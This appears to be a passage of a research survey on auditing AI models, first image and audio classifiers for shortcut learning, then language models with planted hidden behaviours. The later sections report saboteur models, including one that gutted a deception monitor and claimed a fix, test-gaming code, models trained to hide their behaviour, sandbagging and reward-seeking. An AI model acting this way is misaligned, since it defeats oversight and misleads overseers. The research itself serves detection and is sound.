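Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argued that these measures were flawed. They built an ideal heatmap method and one that produced only random noise. On Known Spurious Signal Detection, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the random one 0.965. The measures also use different units for heatmaps, concepts and training examples, so they can't show which kind of explanation works best.

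Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human observer with a classifier. Their models recognised simple computer-generated shapes, and the planted cues were a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds apart using explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. An explanation method's score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means the classifier found no useful information in the explanations.

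| Explanation method | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential examples | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

The random heatmaps scored 51%, as expected. Real heatmaps for images of three-dimensional shapes revealed the shortcut at least 98% of the time, even when the image contained no cue and belonged to an unaffected class. A person would see nothing unusual in these heatmaps. Explanations can therefore contain information about a shortcut that people can't use, which fits the poor results in the user study.

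The experiment shows that this information exists, at least for simple shapes, but it doesn't give auditors a practical way to extract it from a real product. The classifier learned from 70 examples of models with the cue it was looking for, and an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't produce those examples. A notified body might get access to the training data, but it would still have to guess the cue and train perhaps 200 models.

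### Choosing a better explanation method

Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, compared six explanation methods on models that detected an enlarged heart in chest X-rays. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines or a dark obstruction) in 0% to 100% of the positive images. Their main measure was the share of the cue's pixels that fell within the top 10% of the heatmap. They used only images where adding the cue changed the model's answer, so they knew the cue mattered in each case.

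SHAP, which estimates how much each patch of an image contributes to the model's answer, did best among the post hoc methods. It was very good at finding the tag but did poorly on the bright lines, probably because a small tag fits inside one patch while a long line spans several. Guided Backpropagation gave similar scores whether or not the model relied on the cue. This helps explain why, in the earlier study, it was best at marking a known tag but also most prone to false alarms. It may highlight a tag just because the tag has sharp edges.

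Attri-Net performed best overall. Its explanations are part of the model rather than post hoc. It first produces a map of the evidence for each disease, then makes its diagnosis from those maps with a simple formula. *Attri-Net* (2024) reports a further test with a tag reading "CXR-ROOM1", planted only on X-rays showing an enlarged heart. The tag was legible in the model's general explanation for that disease, which applies to the whole class instead of a single image. Faint traces also appeared in the explanation for edema (excess fluid), probably because the two conditions often occur together.

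A reader could notice that text without having suspected a tag, so this is one of the more promising results for finding unknown cues. But writing is an unusually easy cue to recognise, and neither study tested whether people who didn't know about it would find it. An auditor also can't add Attri-Net to a finished product, because the provider has to build the model that way from the start, and a notified body would have no obvious power to require this.

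### Comparing a model with two others

Newer methods try to reduce how much an auditor must know about what a cue looks like. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which compares heatmaps from three models: the model under audit, a model that predicts an attribute that should not matter (such as the patient's sex), and a reference model for the original task, trained on data in which the attribute and the diagnosis are roughly unrelated.

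OSCAR divides each heatmap into regions, ranks them by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then asks whether the audited model and the attribute predictor favour the same regions more than their shared similarity to the reference model would explain. If *r* is the correlation between two models' rankings, with A for the audited model, S for the attribute predictor and B for the reference, the partial correlation is

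(*r*ₐₛ − *r*ₐᵦ*r*ₛᵦ) / √((1 − *r*ₐᵦ²)(1 − *r*ₛᵦ²)),

where the subscripts a, s and β stand for A, S and B. Suppose the audited model's ranking has a correlation of 0.5 with the reference's, and the attribute predictor's has a correlation of 0.4 with it. If the audited model and the attribute predictor correlate at 0.2, the result is 0, because the reference accounts for all of their similarity. If they correlate at 0.8, the result is about 0.76, which suggests a shortcut.

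Achara and colleagues trained models on photographs in which blond hair was almost always linked to women, and on chest X-rays in which fluid around the lungs was almost always linked to one sex. Each set of about 10,000 images had 50 exceptions. The partial correlations were between 0.76 and 0.97. They fell as the researchers added exceptions, towards zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs, so the measure responded to the strength of the link.

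Reducing the influence of the regions that OSCAR had identified raised one hair-colour model's worst-group accuracy from 21% to 75%, while using randomly rearranged maps left it at 21% on average. For the same type of model on chest X-rays, it rose only from 26% to 30%, perhaps because signs of a patient's sex are spread across the image.

An auditor using OSCAR needs to name the attribute and have it recorded for each image, but doesn't need to know what the cue looks like. With those labels, the auditor could calculate worst-group accuracy without OSCAR, and that measure already showed that the models were failing. OSCAR also suggests where in the image the problem lies. In the scanner example, the attribute would be the scanner, and the method should point to the corner with the marker.

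A notified body could probably obtain scanner or sex labels if the provider had kept them. It would also need to train the attribute predictor and reference model, or get the provider to do so, and the reference could be hard to build. In the scanner example, keeping equal numbers of marked and unmarked patients among both the sick and the healthy would leave only 200 of every 1,000 images. Most heatmaps in the OSCAR experiments used the model's internals, but the method can work with other kinds, so the restriction on access to parameters might not rule it out.

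In the study, a simple classifier could predict a person's sex from the internal numbers of the balanced models about as well as from those of the biased ones. Auditors with white-box access therefore can't conclude that a model uses an attribute to reach its answers just because the model encodes it.

### Grouping images by where the model looks

A model may use different shortcuts on different images, and OSCAR's averages can hide this. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (August 2026), Achara, Manickam and colleagues made the same three-model comparison for each image separately, then described each image as a mixture of eight recurring patterns. This resembles SpRAy's grouping of heatmaps, but comparing the model with others separates evidence linked to the attribute from evidence linked to the task.

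One pattern in the photographs of faces shows how this could help an auditor. The model got nine of the ten images that matched it most closely wrong. Of the ten, nine showed men and eight showed people with blond hair. An auditor looking through them would have a good chance of working out that the model struggled with blond men.

The researchers also used the patterns to predict errors. They measured how often each pattern led to a wrong answer on half the test images, then used those rates to rank the other half by risk. With a random ranking, the top 20% of images would contain about 20% of the errors. Across five datasets and two types of model, the riskiest 20% contained between 32% and 74% of the errors. For chest X-rays, the figures were 40% and 57%. A human reviewer could therefore find errors faster by starting with these images, although in several cases most of the errors were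 in the other 80%.

The choice of images was less stable. When the researchers retrained the models, only 26% to 53% of the images selected for one model were also selected for another. The researchers also used test sets with equal numbers of images from every combination of label and attribute, whereas a provider's test data may include very few cases that contradict the shortcut.

This method needs the same labels and additional models as OSCAR, and it examines one attribute at a time. A notified body would therefore face the same obstacles. Achara and colleagues suggest first using slice discovery to list candidate attributes.

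### Describing the cue in words

A September 2026 method for sound recordings comes closest to finding a cue that nobody has named. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, applied it to models that recognised applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. It works as follows:

1. Divide a recording into segments of a tenth of a second, silence different combinations of them, and record how the model's answer changes.
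2. Use these results to estimate each segment's importance, and keep only the most important 10%.
3. Have six audio-language models (AI models that describe sounds in words) say what they hear in the remaining segments.
4. Have a language model summarise the descriptions of 30 recordings per class as a few recurring concepts.
5. Keep a concept only if at least three of the six audio models support it, then have a person decide whether it belongs to the task.

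For each target sound, the researchers trained two models, one on recordings that also contained a second sound and one on recordings without it. They counted the shortcut as learned if the first model did significantly worse when the second sound was absent. Four of the five models had learned it. Each score below is the average of the model's accuracy on target recordings and its accuracy on other recordings.

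| Target and planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Relevant concept found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 94% | 87% | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 90% | 77% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid, female speech | 85% | 58% | "Speaking" |
| Bird, wind | 89% | 71% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | 79% | 80% | None (shortcut not learned) |

The method clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. One of the six audio models had correctly identified the wind, but the method discarded its answer because three models had to agree. This requirement filters out sounds that models report but that aren't in the recordings, so relaxing it might have produced more false positives.

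The method didn't report the planted cue for the dog model or for any of the five models trained without one. This is encouraging, but even if those six models were a random sample, seeing no false alarms would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 39%. The outputs also included some puzzling concepts, which for the applause model trained without laughter were "Beep", "Explosion" and "Crowd Noise". Many of the applause recordings did contain crowds, so "Crowd Noise" might be a real, unplanted shortcut. A human auditor would have to investigate such leads, and the experiment didn't test how well people do that.

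The auditor does not need a list of suspected cues, attribute labels, a reference model or access to the model's internals. A notified body doing its own tests could run the method by querying the model with sample recordings. These should ideally come from the provider's data, which the body can access, because recordings from elsewhere may not contain the cue. The audio models must also be able to describe the cue, which would be harder for a faint hum from one brand of microphone than for laughter.

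## Experiments on searching data and errors for hidden weaknesses

Besides using explanation methods to examine how a model reached its answers, an auditor can search the data the model learned from or the cases it got wrong. These searches often need less access to the model than explanation methods do, and the simplest needs only a spreadsheet.

### Auditing the data set

A data set audit looks for recorded properties, such as the scanner, the hospital or the patient's age, that a model could use as a shortcut. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) introduced G-AUDIT, which scores each property on utility and detectability. Utility is how much the property reveals about the right answer, and detectability is how well a neural network can recognise the property from the image. A likely shortcut scores high on both. Detectability matters because the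 model receives only the image and can't use a property that has no effect on the image.

G-AUDIT measures utility as mutual information, which is the drop in uncertainty about the label once someone knows the property:

utility = H(label) − H(label | property)

H is uncertainty in bits. For a label that is "sick" with probability *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). Half the patients in the scanner example are sick, so H is 1 bit before anyone checks for the marker. Anyone who knows whether the marker is present can guess the diagnosis with 90% accuracy, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the marker's utility is 0.53 bits. At the second hospital, where half of each group has the marker, its utility is zero.

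To measure detectability, G-AUDIT trains a network to predict the property from the image and compares its predictions on held-out images with the records. A network that recognised only the disease would still predict the scanner correctly 90% of the time, so G-AUDIT trains separate networks on sick and healthy patients. A printed marker is easy to see, so its detectability should be close to the maximum of 1.

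Drenkow and colleagues applied the method to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions, which models learn to classify as malignant or benign.

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
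| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three riskiest properties concern the photograph, so an audit limited to age, sex and skin colour would have missed them. Image size is probably a proxy for the type of camera or the clinic. The networks could still detect an image's original size after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. In a similar test on doctors' notes, the clinical specialty predicted stigmatising language better than the patient's race or sex did in two of three tasks.

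These utilities look small, so the researchers estimated how much harm they could do. They added an artificial watermark to the images, varied how closely it matched the diagnosis, and trained a model each time. They then tested each model on images where the watermark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. At the utilities in the table, the models' AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so guessing gives 0.5. This is a worst case, since few clinics' images would reverse a cue completely. The marker in the X-ray example has about ten times the utility of any property in the table.

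A high score doesn't prove that a property is spurious. If radiologists had recorded a real sign of disease that matched the diagnosis 88% of the time, its utility would be 0.47 bits, nearly as high as the marker's. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide which properties a model may use. A model can also fail in ways that low scores don't reveal. Skin colour had no utility here, but a model could still do badly on dark skin if it had seen few examples. Two properties could also predict the label together even if neither is informative alone, and checking every combination runs into the computational limits on searching subgroups.

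G-AUDIT can't score a marker that nobody recorded, but a related record might still reveal the problem. In the example, the scanner's serial number would work as well as the marker itself. Suppose the files held only the hospital department, and the department matched the marker on 80% of images, with the mismatches at random. The department's utility would be about 0.17 bits, still three times that of anything in the skin data. If the files contained no related record, someone would have to suspect the marker and label the images by hand. Drenkow and colleagues also excluded skin images with any missing value, so they could have missed a shortcut confined to poorly documented images.

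With good records, though, a data set audit can find cues that people can't see. *Data AUDIT* (2023), an earlier version of the method, reliably identified nearly imperceptible artifacts in tests involving hundreds of trained models. A notified body can normally get the data it needs, and it wouldn't have to train any models to measure utility alone. I expect this to be the cheapest way to find the marker.

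### Grouping the errors

Slice discovery starts from the model's mistakes. It usually has three steps:

1. Turn each case into a list of numbers that captures what it looks like, often by taking the internal numbers of the audited model or of a foundation model.
2. Group similar cases with the same correct label, and pick out the groups with many errors.
3. Have a person or a language model describe what the cases in each group have in common.

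The marker model makes 100 errors on the first hospital's test. If the list of numbers reflects the corner of the image, the healthy patients should split into 450 without a marker, all classified correctly, and 50 with one, all classified wrongly. A person looking through those 50 would have a good chance of spotting the marker. The 50 sick patients whom the model misses are harder to describe because their common feature is the absence of a marker. If the numbers mostly describe lungs, neither group may appear.

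Some methods, such as Slice Finder and DivExplorer, avoid the third step by searching combinations of recorded attributes, so each group comes with a description. But *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that these methods depend on the attributes being available, which is also a limitation of G-AUDIT.

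Delzer and Bender tested how well SpRAy, which groups heatmaps instead of errors, recovers small groups when data are scarce. They built data sets of 1,000 images in which a cue nearly always matched the label in at least one class. The exceptions formed 12 groups in all, each with ten images. In the table, a group counts as recovered if most of the images SpRAy assigned to it belonged there.

| Cue | Small groups | Recovered |
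|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the background | 3 | 3 |
| Strength of a watermark on a face photograph | 3 | 1 |
| Colour of a tissue slide, which differed between two hospitals | 3 | 2 |
| Sex of the person in a photograph | 3 | 0 |

An auditor would probably find fewer than half the groups. Delzer and Bender knew what cue they were looking for, tried many settings, and drew most of the group boundaries by hand because automatic clustering almost never gave usable results. They doubt that someone who didn't know the cue could have repeated their success. Ten images is very few, though, and larger groups might be easier to find. But SpRAy also made errors with larger groups in a set of ovarian follicle images with a naturally occurring cue. The two smaller groups in that set had more than 100 images each, and 24% and 37% of the images that SpRAy assigned to them didn't belong there.

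Some of the failures were still useful. On the tissue slides, SpRAy picked out images with a black bar across them, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. In the face photographs, it often grouped people by background colour. The researchers treated both patterns as distractions from the cues they had chosen, but an auditor would want to investigate them.

### Changing the suspected cue

A perturbation test changes one feature of the input and counts how often the answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues, for example, computed their spurious score by adding a cue to images that lacked it. A careful auditor would also test an unrelated mark of the same size, to check whether the model reacts to any alteration.

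A high rate of changed answers indicates a weakness only if the cue should not affect the answer. In *Fairness is Not Flat*, Rodriguez-Alvarez (2026) trained a model to predict from American census records whether people had high incomes. Adding large capital gains to the records of people on low incomes changed every prediction. The paper calls this a shortcut, but capital gains are a form of income, so the model may have been right to use them. When Rodriguez-Alvarez retrained the model without that field, the rate necessarily fell to zero. A more informative test changed people's family status to "husband", which altered 21.2% of the original model's predictions and 7.7% of the retrained model's. This suggests that removing capital gains also reduced reliance on family status, although it is a single small experiment.

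An auditor with no particular cue in mind can use a program to choose what to change in an image. Counterfactual generators, like the ones used to audit skin cancer systems, alter an image until the model changes its answer. An expert then judges whether the right answer has changed as well. In Delzer and Bender's photographs of faces, for example, one altered image showed a person who had started to smile, while another had a stronger watermark but an unchanged expression. The share of altered images on which the expert agrees with the model is called feedback accuracy. For the marker model it should be close to zero, since the generator would mostly add or remove markers and a radiologist would see that the lungs were unchanged. The method works only if the generator can produce the cue and the expert can judge the result.

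### Testing on data from elsewhere

In many benchmarks, the test data come from a different source than the training data, such as another hospital or another style of picture. On most of these benchmarks, models that do better on the original data also do better on the new data. This pattern, called accuracy on the line, seems reassuring because a model that scored well by using a shortcut should do worse when the data change.

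Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that accuracy on the line shows a fault in the benchmarks. They derived mathematical conditions under which a shift in the data will reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature, and found that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they checked showed accuracy on the line, so these benchmarks probably don't test for shortcuts.

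The scanner example shows how this can happen. The marker model is wrong exactly when the marker is misleading, which is 10% of the time at the first hospital. Suppose a third hospital has different patients and newer machines, and the marker is misleading 11% of the time there. The marker model would score 89% and the disease model 88%, so the model that relies on the shortcut would still rank first, as it does at the first hospital, even though the data have shifted. The disease model scores higher only when the marker is misleading more than 12% of the time.

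Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a news article about this work, describes a real case in which a model learned to recognise collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert as treatment. Testing the model at a new hospital would not expose the problem if that hospital also X-rays most of these patients after treatment. An auditor needs X-rays of untreated patients, for whom a missed diagnosis is most dangerous.

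If the standard benchmarks reflect ordinary changes between sites, and most such changes don't reverse a cue, as their defenders could argue, then a good score is evidence about how a model will perform at similar sites. It is still poor evidence that the model has no shortcuts. An auditor can check a benchmark by running a model with a known shortcut on it. If that model ranks near the top, the benchmark can't screen for that shortcut.

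The defenders' argument is weaker if the benchmarks already contain the failures but averaging hides them. In the later paper on aggregation, Salaudeen and colleagues looked for these failures with a method called OODSelect. For each benchmark, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models, recorded which new images each model got right, and searched for a subset of images on which the models with the best original scores did worst.

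For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections and tested them on a fifth. Over all 71,433 images in the fifth collection, the correlation between accuracy on the original collections and accuracy on the new one was 0.86. On a subset of 55,000 images (77%), it was −0.60. Random subsets didn't show this reversal, and neither did the images that models most often got wrong. The reversal also held for models the researchers had kept out of the search, so it was not an accident of the models used to choose the images. The subset was much smaller in a benchmark of drawings and photographs, where a clear reversal appeared in at most 6% of the images.

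A reversal suggests a shortcut but doesn't identify it. The subset of wildlife photographs was fairly easy to describe, with animals partly hidden or photographed in infrared. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients had a certain category of problems in the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% overall, which would tell an auditor little. A reversal could also have another cause. If the fifth hospital labeled borderline images by a different convention, the models that had best learned the old convention might do worst on those images. OODSelect also needs hundreds of models and correct labels for the new images, while an auditor usually has only one model to examine.

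Labels are expensive, so researchers have developed ways to predict a model's accuracy on new data without them, for example from how confident the model is. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they worked reasonably well on groups in the data without strong spurious correlations but failed on groups with them. The marker model is an extreme example. At both hospitals, half the images have a marker, so the model calls 500 of every 1,000 patients sick. Because its outputs look the same at each hospital, the true diagnoses are needed to detect that its accuracy has fallen from 90% to 50%.

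### Finding and repairing shortcuts with little data

An auditor who finds a shortcut will usually send the model back for repair, and then has to judge whether the repair worked. An April 2026 study by Delzer and Bender compared five repair methods on nine data sets, including the follicle images. In the eight data sets they constructed, each small group had only eight images for training and two for validation (tuning the model and choosing between versions).

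An ordinary score can be misleading for an unrepaired model. On one set of tissue slides, such a model scored 99% on the validation images but 55% on a test with equal numbers from every group. Its accuracy on its worst group was 9%.

The next table averages the results over the nine data sets. Every method except CFKD received each image's correct group label. The group average is the unweighted mean of the accuracies on the four groups.

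| Method | How it repairs the model | Group average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFKD | Adds altered images, with an expert's labels, to the training data | 84% | 63% |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to the cue during retraining | 79% | 61% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the cue from the model's internal numbers | 75% | 48% |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | 71% | 48% |
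| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 69% | 36% |
| None | | 65% | 22% |

CFKD had the best group average on six of the nine data sets and came second on two others. But Bender helped develop it. The "expert" in these experiments was a second model trained on balanced data, and a human expert might be slower and less consistent. CFKD also needed the most computing power.

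No method worked reliably on every dataset. On one version of the tissue slides, CFKD left the group average unchanged and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42% to 36%. DFR often had almost nothing to learn from, because the models had already memorised the few images it used for retraining. Results usually got worse when SpRAy supplied the group labels. For example, RR-ClArC's group average on the follicle images dropped from 80% to 69%, below the unrepaired model's 73%. On two sets of photographs sorted by hair colour, SpRAy's labels were too poor for the researchers to try the methods that relied on them.

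Choosing between repaired versions was also difficult. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a developer may keep a version because of one lucky guess. The researchers could tell which repairs had worked because their test sets were much larger. The one for tissue slides had 1,700 images in each group, a number that a hospital might never reach for a rare disease.

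### When the cue never misleads

If the first hospital had sent every sick patient to the marking scanner and every healthy one elsewhere, the marker model would score 100%, and slice discovery would have no errors to group. Two of the four groups would be empty, so nobody could calculate their accuracy.

G-AUDIT would assign the scanner the maximum utility of 1 bit if someone had recorded which scanner was used. Someone who suspected the marker could also expose the model by pasting one onto a healthy patient's X-ray. A counterfactual generator might need neither the record nor the suspicion, because it creates the missing images itself. Delzer and Bender cite earlier work in which CFKD reduced a model's reliance on a cue even when the small groups contained no examples. The expert must still recognise that a healthy patient with a marker is healthy.

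All these methods therefore depend on a record of the cue, a suspicion about it, or cases, collected or constructed, in which the cue suggests the wrong answer. Records are probably the easiest of the three to get, and they help auditors get the other two. If the scanner and diagnosis are recorded for each case, an auditor can look up the exceptions to a cue instead of hoping that a random sample contains enough of them.

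## Experiments on auditing language models with planted behaviours

An X-ray model has one task, so an auditor can test it on a sample of X-rays and count the errors. A general-purpose language model writes code, gives advice and summarises documents, and no fixed test set covers everything people ask of it. Its flaws may also be tendencies that appear only in some contexts. For example, a model might favour one country's interests only when a conversation turns to foreign policy, and it could do so without saying anything false. An auditor who never raised the subject would see nothing wrong.

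Ordinary training can produce such flaws, much as it produces shortcuts in image models. Developers finish a language model by training it on many data sets, each meant to teach one kind of behaviour, and the model can also learn accidental patterns in each set. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that rejects true facts when a question presents them in a particular format. The paper's search tool, SURF, needs only black-box access and found unintended behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3, but measuring how many such a tool misses requires planted behaviours.

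### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a set of 56 models for testing auditors. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia in policy discussions. A third, when it can't solve a programming problem, writes code that only passes the given tests and presents it as a complete solution.

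The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. Training on these descriptions was enough to make the models behave that way.

Many of the models then described their behaviour when asked, which would have made the audits too easy. So the researchers used an automated attacker to extract confessions, rewrote them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the rewritten versions. For half the models they used KTO, which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid, and these models confessed less often. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training against confession give 56 models.

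The auditor was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target and set the target's standing instructions, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the agent had to submit ten guesses. A run succeeded if another language model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

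With ordinary chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all change the form of the text that the target receives:

- Prefilling lets the auditor write the first words of the target's reply, which the target then has to continue.
- User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own.
- Text completion drops the chat format altogether and has the target continue a piece of raw text.

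These tools helped only with scaffolding, in which a second model writes many varied inputs, runs them all and gives the agent the results.

| Tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion with scaffolding | 58.0% |
| User sampling with scaffolding | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with scaffolding | 51.6% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
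| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

User sampling worked well on the model that was always positive to Anthropic's staff. When the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and found the favouritism. On models with the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs for one way of planting the behaviour and 14 of 16 for the other.

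The averages combine very different success rates for different behaviours. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but on one model it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16. If every run had the same 35.5% chance of success, at least one of five runs would find the behaviour 89% of the time, but repetition helps much less when the agent keeps failing to raise the relevant subject.

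### Tools that read the model's internals

The benchmark also included five white-box tools. Two steer the model by adding numbers to its internal state, for example to push it towards honest answers. Sparse autoencoders break the internal state down into features that often have a recognisable meaning. Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's internal state in words. The logit lens shows which words the model would be most likely to produce based on its internal state partway through its calculation.

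On average, these tools beat ordinary chat for only one of the four types of target.

| How the researchers planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Change from ordinary chat, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Rewritten answers only | +6.7 |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Rewritten answers only | Less than 1 either way |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 |

The models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession were the easiest to audit, with an average success rate of 51.3% across all tools. The hardest were the models trained on conversations and then with KTO, at 22.2%. On those, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Scaffolded text completion had a high average largely because it found more than 80% of the behaviours in the models trained on documents. It may have worked well on those models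 because continuing a raw document closely resembles how they learned the behaviours.

Some white-box tools surfaced useful evidence that the agent failed to use. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it. First, the agent often neglected its tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it. Second, some tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Third, the agent sometimes failed to form a useful hypothesis from the right clue. For the model that writes code only to pass tests, a sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code.

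The third problem resembles an earlier result with heatmaps, where a classifier could extract evidence of a shortcut that people were unlikely to see. But part of the gap may come from using Haiku 4.5 as the agent. Much more capable models are now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

Better tools have already changed the ranking of auditing methods. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of copies of a base model, each to have a known behaviour. They then trained a single add-on, a small set of extra parameters, that made each copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the add-on to a new model derived from the same base. On AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 59% of runs with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best earlier white-box tool. The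 lead over black-box methods may be smaller than these results suggest, since AuditBench's own figure for scaffolded text completion is 58.0%.

Steering towards honesty, the worst tool in the original tests, improved even more. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of about 83% to 91% on the models trained on documents, up from 35% to 39% with the original version. These models are the easier half of the targets, and scaffolded text completion does about as well on them. Even so, the white-box tools evidently did poorly in the original benchmark in large part because of how they were built.

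The add-ons work best on models resembling the ones used to train them, a weakness that matters for real audits. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that an earlier version of the method was fragile when developers had trained the target with different settings. They raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench models by 4.7 points by blending pairs of training models to create more varied examples. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours that were already in the base model when they trained the add-on, and the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. Auditors would usually face the same problem with an accidental flaw from the developer's main training, because they would have no earlier, clean version of the model to start from.

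### Anthropic's blind test

In AuditBench, an agent works alone to find a single planted behaviour. Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it carries out before releasing a model, in which a person reviews the results of an automated search. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and prepared two benign versions for comparison. Anthropic's in-house version of Petri then ran the models through simulated situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions.

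A researcher who normally reviews such audits had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was one and less than 50% confidence that each benign model was. In one transcript that exposed a saboteur, the user asked the model to repair a crashing program that monitors AI systems for deception. The model emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so the program could no longer detect anything, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

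The automated audit alone flagged only one of the three saboteurs, the one trained to do as much damage as possible. For the other two, it scored and summarised nearly all the individual transcripts correctly but lost the evidence when it combined them. For example, if 1,980 transcripts averaged 2 out of 10 for worrying behaviour and another 20 showed blatant sabotage and scored 10, the overall average would be only 2.08. The benign models also behaved erratically at times, more so than the publicly available Claude models, which made such a small rise harder to notice. The overall report also left out the incriminating transcripts, which the reviewer found by reading those with the highest scores.

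As with worst-group accuracy, the remedy is to look at the worst cases as well as the mean. That was possible here without knowing what the saboteurs did, because the automated scores had already ranked the worst transcripts first.

Three saboteurs are a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from all saboteurs, catching all three would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%. They were also unusually easy to catch. Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained them to hide, and each sometimes did things that nobody could mistake for an accident. Two of the three could also give themselves away when they reasoned in writing about their plans or completed a sentence the auditor had started. The sabotage spread to some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to see it.

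A model that performed only slightly below its ability, and whose errors looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to identify. The auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks with what it was capable of, and Treutlein and colleagues haven't seen their automated agents do this well. A model might also behave well whenever it recognised a test.

### Following the grader instead of the user

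Some flaws survive testing because the tests reward them. Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it expects a grader to reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second case reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can distinguish the two by watching what the model does, just as nobody can tell from a model's answers that it relies on a scanner marker if the marker always matches the correct answer.

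Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, created the missing cases by changing a model's beliefs. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and users prefer the opposite. A matching set of documents swapped the two preferences. They trained one copy of the model on each set, gave both copies the same tasks, and compared the results. For a behaviour *f*, such as using double quotation marks in code, the measure is

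gap = *R*(grader prefers *f*, users oppose it) − *R*(grader opposes *f*, users prefer it),

where *R* is how often the copy does *f*. If the rates are 80% and 30%, the gap is +50 points and the model sides with the grader. A negative gap means that it sides with users. (For most comparisons the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.)

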